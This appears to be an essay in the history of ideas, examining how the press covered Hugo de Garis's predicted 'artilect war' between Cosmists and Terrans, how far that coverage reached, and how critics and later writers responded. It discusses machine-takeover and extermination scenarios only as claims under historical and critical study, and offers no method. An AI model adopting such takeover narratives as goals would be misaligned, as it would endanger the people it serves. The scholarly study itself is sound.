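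Television and conference organisers preferred to set de Garis against an optimist. In *Human v2.0*, a 2006 programme in the BBC's science series *Horizon*, the optimist was Ray Kurzweil and the pessimist was de Garis, who later advertised the programme in his conference paper as "a clash of opinions". IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the same roles for a conference debate that year, with J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute promising utopia and de Garis predicting the worst war in history. Both sides of such a debate assume that the machines are coming, which makes it less balanced than it sounds. Neither pairing included a doubter who might have asked how a shoe detector could lead to a godlike machine.

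Documentary makers let de Garis explain his views. *Building Gods*, which circulated online as a rough cut from about 2006, set out his beliefs and Warwick's. Its title echoes de Garis's slogan, "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?" He described the artilect war again in an extract from *Singularity or Bust* that went online in November 2013, three years after he retired.

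The five articles below show how much of his reasoning reached readers.

| Article | How the machines become intelligent | Who fights whom | Why billions would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent, about November 1999 | By scaling up a kitten's brain | Unclear; the ending suggests robots against people | No reason given |
| *The Age*, reposted by Colvin, January 2000 | By adding neurons | Nobody; two sides hold a debate | No war deaths mentioned |
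| Jeppesen, about 2003–04 | By one bit per atom, plus de Garis's own technology | Two unnamed sides | No war deaths mentioned |
| Riggs, 2001–06 | By having far more components | Cosmists and Terrans | The graph of past wars |
| Vice, 2009 | By copying the brain once neuroscientists understand it | Cosmists and Terrans, perhaps with a third camp | Future weapons, and the passions of a fight for survival |

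The fullest version of de Garis's argument appeared in the article with the silliest presentation, Vice's interview *You're Gonna Die!*. The print edition ran in volume 16, number 4, which dates it to 2009, beside a photograph from a book of skulls. The online introduction promised an intelligence explosion "within the next 30 years" that would kill the interviewer, the reader and nearly everyone else. In the interview, de Garis said the war would come late in the century, by which time many of those readers would already have died of other causes. But the interviewer printed his answers at length, so people who read the interview learned what he thought. The more sober articles paraphrased him and left out most of his reasoning.

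### Who supplied the drama

The vocabulary and tone of the articles are much more likely to have come from de Garis himself than from journalists packaging a researcher with a complicated worry as a doom-monger, because the same phrases appear in his own writing.

*The Age* in January 2000 and Goertzel's profile the following year both quote de Garis as saying, "I feel a strong moral obligation to stimulate discussion on this enormous question". Goertzel's version still refers to "next century's global politics", so de Garis had probably written it before 2000 and kept it for reuse. He told Goertzel that he was trying to "raise the alarm" in the world media, and he told *The Independent* that his two life goals were to build the brains and to raise the alarm. The line about the father of gigadeath is in *The Independent* and in the book draft.

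He had already done this in the 1980s for his "masculist" campaign, coining a set of terms that included "fluffies" for dependent housewives and "FIPs" for financially independent persons. He offered the set to European reporters, who "lapped it up". With "artilects", "Cosmists" and "gigadeath", he applied the same technique to a bigger subject. Reporters who used these words also accepted his division of humanity into two armies.

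He also kept count of his press coverage. The Krasnow Institute's 1999 seminar notice, *Dr. Hugo de Garis*, lists "hundreds of international media reports" alongside his journal articles and patents, and he told Jeppesen that he used to get two international media hits a week. He believed that making ATR famous partly offset his bad relations with its managers. He attributes that fame to the claim to be building the first artificial brain and doesn't mention his warning.

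The packaging theory better explains the skulls, the headlines and above all the omissions. Reporters rarely needed to exaggerate what de Garis said, because they could simply leave out his caveats that speed isn't intelligence, that the dangerous machines were decades away, and that people would do the killing.

None of this settles whether de Garis meant his warnings. In a reply to Moss's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became well known for his own warnings about AI, suspected that de Garis and Joy enjoyed "acting concerned" in front of television cameras. He also saw no sign that either was trying to prevent the disasters they predicted. This second criticism is serious, because de Garis asked for discussion but went on building, and the "first shot" headline doesn't read like the work of someone trying to avoid a war.

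But de Garis had published the warning by 1990, before he had a laboratory to promote, and he has continued to give it since he stopped having one. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a recent interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which de Garis is impressed by current AI systems, doubts that anyone can guarantee control over machines that improve themselves, and still can't decide between the Cosmists and the Terrans. He probably enjoyed the press attention, but he also seems to have believed what he told reporters.

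## Did the coverage shape public images of AI risk?

De Garis was in the news early and said memorable things, so he may have shaped how people now imagine the dangers of AI. For the coverage to have had that effect, many people must have seen it, it must have given them a picture they weren't already getting elsewhere, and people must have drawn on that picture in later discussions.

### How many people saw it

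Most of the figures come from de Garis. The Krasnow Institute's 1999 notice mentions "hundreds of international media reports", which is a count of articles and broadcasts rather than readers or viewers. Some of the reports probably copied others, as Bioprocess Online's story copied *New Scientist*'s. The notice also credits his website with nearly 40,000 hits, a modest audience even if each hit came from a different person. De Garis forecast several hundred million viewers for the Discovery Channel film, but he may have been thinking of everyone who could receive the channel. Far fewer people would have watched the ten-minute film, which Moss came across at two in the morning.

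Independent evidence is scarce, and little of it is about de Garis in particular. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, a web page arguing that machines won't take over, Chris Malcolm (2000) complained that the idea of a machine takeover had received a lot of publicity in newspapers in many countries and on television and radio. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. So the idea had reached a large public by 2000, but de Garis was only one of several people promoting it.

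Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, came closer to measuring an audience in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30% had read at least one book in a genre in which he includes de Garis's *The Artilect War*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. The survey measured book reading, not exposure to the press, and robotics enthusiasts are much more likely than other people to read such books. If de Garis came well behind Moravec and Kurzweil even among them, his book can't have had many readers among the general public.

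De Garis did not think his message had spread far. In his 2008 conference paper on the artilect war, after more than ten years of giving interviews about artilects, he wrote that the debate was "still largely confined to the technocrats" and that philosophers were largely unaware of it. He was appealing to philosophers to take up the subject, so he had some reason to stress how little they knew. Earlier in the same paper, however, he claimed that the debate had already started in China and the English-speaking countries.

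### Which danger they saw

The unusual part of de Garis's message was the war between people. Audiences already knew about murderous machines from the cinema.

Reporters who gave de Garis enough space usually mentioned the two human camps. But headlines and pictures reach more people than the later paragraphs of an interview, and most of them, from "Man vs. Machine" to the Discovery Channel's skulls, conveyed the danger from machines instead. The headline on Shinney's review in the Utah State student newspaper, which described a "war over the building of super computers", was probably the most accurate, but it presumably had one of the smallest readerships.

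De Garis's own wording made the confusion more likely. A reader who sees the phrase "artilect war" without an explanation will probably assume that the artilects are doing the fighting. His slogan about building gods or "our potential exterminators" doesn't mention the war between humans.

The idea of humans fighting a war over machines also predates de Garis. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" halves the population. De Garis added a date, a technology and a much larger death toll, but a later writer who imagines such a war did not necessarily get the idea from him.

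### What the lecture votes measured

De Garis's one kind of evidence about what people thought after hearing him was the votes at his lectures. He asked whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe humanity out, and he said the votes usually split about 50/50.

These votes can't show what the public thought. The voters were unrepresentative, and they had just spent an hour or so listening to de Garis's account of the choice. The groups could also be tiny, and in the vote that Riggs reported, only 17 people took a side. Even if de Garis had picked them at random from the whole population, the margin of error would have been about 23 percentage points, which allows for anything from a clear Terran majority to an overwhelming Cosmist one.

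The wording is also a problem because de Garis asked about the risk that machines would kill people but did not mention the war between people. Someone could vote yes because they thought extermination was unlikely, without having any view on whether the dispute would turn violent.

An even split also does not have to mean a bitter conflict. De Garis noticed that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent", which a yes-or-no vote hides. An audience of ambivalent people will split about evenly, as will one divided between two groups of fanatics, but only the fanatics are likely to start a war. His observation suggests that his audiences were ambivalent.

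The votes are even weaker evidence of the press's influence. Holding a vote before the lecture as well as after it would at least have separated the views people already held from the effect of what de Garis told them.

### How informed readers reacted

The most reliably dated reactions come from the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Its members had been discussing intelligent machines for years, so they didn't represent the general public well, but they were important to later debates about AI.

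On 28 August 1997, the day Wired News published its interview, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) summarised it for the list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. He correctly relayed the war between humans, in which the Cosmists escape into space to build their artilects and the Terrans pursue them "with intent to destroy". He also saw how this differed from Moravec's view that the machines in space would leave the Earth alone for some time. An attentive reader could therefore get de Garis's own picture from the press. But Finney returned to the more familiar picture at the end, joking that de Garis had a way to go "before his machines take over".

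Eliezer Yudkowsky was harsher about the machine. On 26 January 2000, he pointed out that a human brain has hundreds of regions with different local wiring, an overall design that connects them, and ways of learning that take in more structure from the world. Unless de Garis had a plan for giving his network that much richness, Yudkowsky wrote, he would end up with "a big honkin' earthworm". One of the Slashdot critics had made a similar point, but most newspapers had not.

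That June, when Moss posted the announcement of the Discovery Channel film, he joked, "This is all Bill Joy's fault!" Joy had published his warning in *Wired* two months earlier, and Moss evidently expected everyone on the list to think of Joy first. Yudkowsky corrected him, writing that de Garis had been doing this "long before Bill Joy arrived on the scene". He accused both men of performing for the cameras, and thought they had chosen their forecasts and remedies purely for drama, not realism.

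Anders Sandberg was more generous. He thought de Garis was exaggerating and might worsen the conflict he said he wanted to avoid by setting up the two sides in advance "in a very cartoonish manner". But he credited de Garis with at least trying to think ahead about what AI would do to philosophy and ideology. Moss replied that this was too much credit, because a gigadeath war did nothing to address those questions. Moss was disturbed by the comparison with nuclear weapons, which treated a mind as a threat merely because it was more capable than ours.

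Sandberg's worry deserves more attention than it got. Telling people that two camps exist and will try to kill each other could help divide them into those camps, which would make the warning itself a small danger. But there is no sign that this happened, and nobody in these exchanges identified as a Cosmist or a Terran.

Brian Atkins, who helped fund Yudkowsky's new Singularity Institute that same year, asked Sandberg how anyone could debate something with an unknowable outcome. But he then proposed asking how far people could manage the risk, how it compared with the risk of *not* developing AI, and whom one would want to develop it first. These questions are much closer to later arguments about AI than anything about Cosmists and Terrans. De Garis's film had a kind of influence, because it gave the list an occasion to discuss them, but Atkins did not take the questions from the film.

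### A reply from two academics

Blay Whitby and Kane Oliver (2000) answered de Garis at greater length in *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, dated 17 March 2000, five days before he debated Warwick in Zurich. They discussed him together with Warwick and Moravec, and argued that a machine takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable.

Their main objection was that intelligence doesn't bring power. The cleverest people do not rule human societies, and a machine would need great effort to take control of one. Whitby and Oliver asked why a machine would bother, and complained that most writers assumed it would want to. This objection works well against Warwick, whose whole argument relied on superior intelligence, but less well against de Garis, because a war between people requires only that enough of them believe the machines might turn on humanity. Whitby and Oliver noticed that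 his scenario depended on the motives of humans who favoured the machines, but they still classed it with Warwick's as a prediction of robot tyranny.

Whitby and Oliver worked from the second draft of de Garis's book, which he had put on the web. They had his full argument and still treated him mainly as a man who predicted that robots would take over. Someone who had seen only a headline was unlikely to understand his view better, which weakens the case that the press spread his distinct picture.

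In their conclusion, Whitby and Oliver congratulated Warwick, de Garis and Moravec on "sparking public debate" and suggested that it was time for "a little more reason". This is the most direct statement by contemporaries that de Garis affected the public, though he shares the credit with the other two. Whitby and Oliver also feared that journalists reported such predictions too often and too sensationally, and that this could distort the public image of AI and lead to needless legal limits on research. But they offered no evidence of what the public believed.

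### Warwick, Joy and the Terminator

Other people were presenting similar images at the same time, often to larger audiences. In the *Terminator* films, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED summarises them, a military computer network starts a nuclear fire that kills three billion people, and the survivors fight the machines. The first two films came out in 1984 and 1991, years before *Wired* interviewed de Garis. In *The Robots Are Coming*, a study of more recent unease about AI, Paul Atkinson writes that newer productions such as *Ex Machina* and *Westworld* have taken the hazards of AI "to a much wider audience" than articles and books do.

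Warwick had much the same role in the press as de Garis. His *March of the Machines* first appeared in 1997, the year of both *Wired* interviews. The publisher of the later paperback promised that the book took the threats of horror films "out of the realm of fiction and into the real world". Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) opens with the plot of *The Matrix* and then introduces Warwick as the scientist who thinks it isn't just Hollywood.

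British AI researchers directed their complaints about their public image at Warwick. Simon Colton wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (2000) on behalf of the committee of the country's largest AI society, which objected to Warwick giving the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures for children. The committee said that Warwick had often repeated the claim that people would become the slaves of robots, and called him a "masterful self-publicist". Colton doesn't mention de Garis. This is not very surprising, since the lectures prompted the article, but it suggests that de Garis was not the obvious person to blame in Britain.

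Joy is the more important comparison because people noticed his essay's effect at once. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he warned that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves and get out of control. The people he said had alarmed him were Kurzweil, whom he met in a hotel bar in 1998; Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted; and Moravec, whose book *Robot* he read at about the same time. He also went back to Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology. Joy never names de Garis, though the magazine that published the essay had profiled de Garis 28 months earlier. He could have read the profile and forgotten it, but his account gives no reason to think de Garis influenced him.

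Joy did not repeat de Garis's prediction of an artilect war either. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, which is roughly what Terrans want, but he expected to achieve this through treaties, inspections and a code of ethics for scientists, with the abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. He foresaw "strong resistance" to the loss of privacy and freedom that inspections would bring.

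The journalist Andrew Smith (2001), in *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*, wrote that Joy's essay had made "an immediate and lasting impact" in the United States. Smith then looked for other scientists who expected machines to transform or replace humanity. He quoted Moravec, Warwick, Kurzweil, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, the physicist Freeman Dyson and British Telecom's resident futurologist, among others, but did not mention de Garis. A single article can leave out anyone, but de Garis was an obvious candidate for this one, which was about scientists frightened by science and appeared about six months after the Discovery Channel film.

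### Traces in later writing

De Garis continued to appear in the literature. Geraci treated *The Artilect War* as part of a genre he called "Apocalyptic AI", which he argued kept the structure of Jewish and Christian prophecy but dropped God. In that prophecy, God destroys a corrupt world and gives the faithful new bodies in a perfect one. Apocalyptic AI replaces God with evolution and has technology free the mind from a slow and mortal body. Geraci cites de Garis on the shortness of human life, the idea that the laws of physics may favour the rise of artilects, and the hope of building robotic gods.

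This describes the Cosmists quite well but is a poor fit for de Garis's forecast as a whole, in which billions die and no one is guaranteed a paradise. Geraci's article doesn't discuss the war. Geraci also treats de Garis as a supporting figure, with Moravec and Kurzweil as the principal authors. He cites public consequences of Kurzweil's work: an appearance before Congress, a congressional report that discusses Kurzweil's ideas, and a university founded on them. He gives no comparable examples for de Garis.

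Histories of AI risk often omit de Garis, but this is weaker evidence against his influence than it seems. *TASRA* (2023), a paper that classifies the large-scale risks of AI, includes a short history running from Butler through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good to writers of this century, including Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. It jumps from 1966 to 2001, so it also omits Warwick, Moravec and Joy. An essay on the AI apocalypse, published by the Social Science Research Council in February 2026, follows Geraci in introducing the subject through Moravec and Kurzweil.

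*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists de Garis's book *The Artilect War* among its references, as does *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the view that AI could bring about catastrophe gradually. These references show that some scholars know of the book, but not that it shaped their idea of the danger. Nor does the lack of a reference rule out influence on the public, since people can absorb an image from television without remembering where they got it.

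De Garis's influence is easier to trace through the words he invented than through his ideas, because hardly anyone would arrive at "gigadeath" and "artilect war" independently. Both terms still turn up, as in the newsletter essay *Countdown to Gigadeath*, where joebot applies them to the AI race between the United States and China and describes a few "tech geeks" who would sacrifice humanity to create a digital god. This is recognisably de Garis's picture, with humans on both sides of the conflict, but joebot could have taken it from de Garis's book as easily as from the press.
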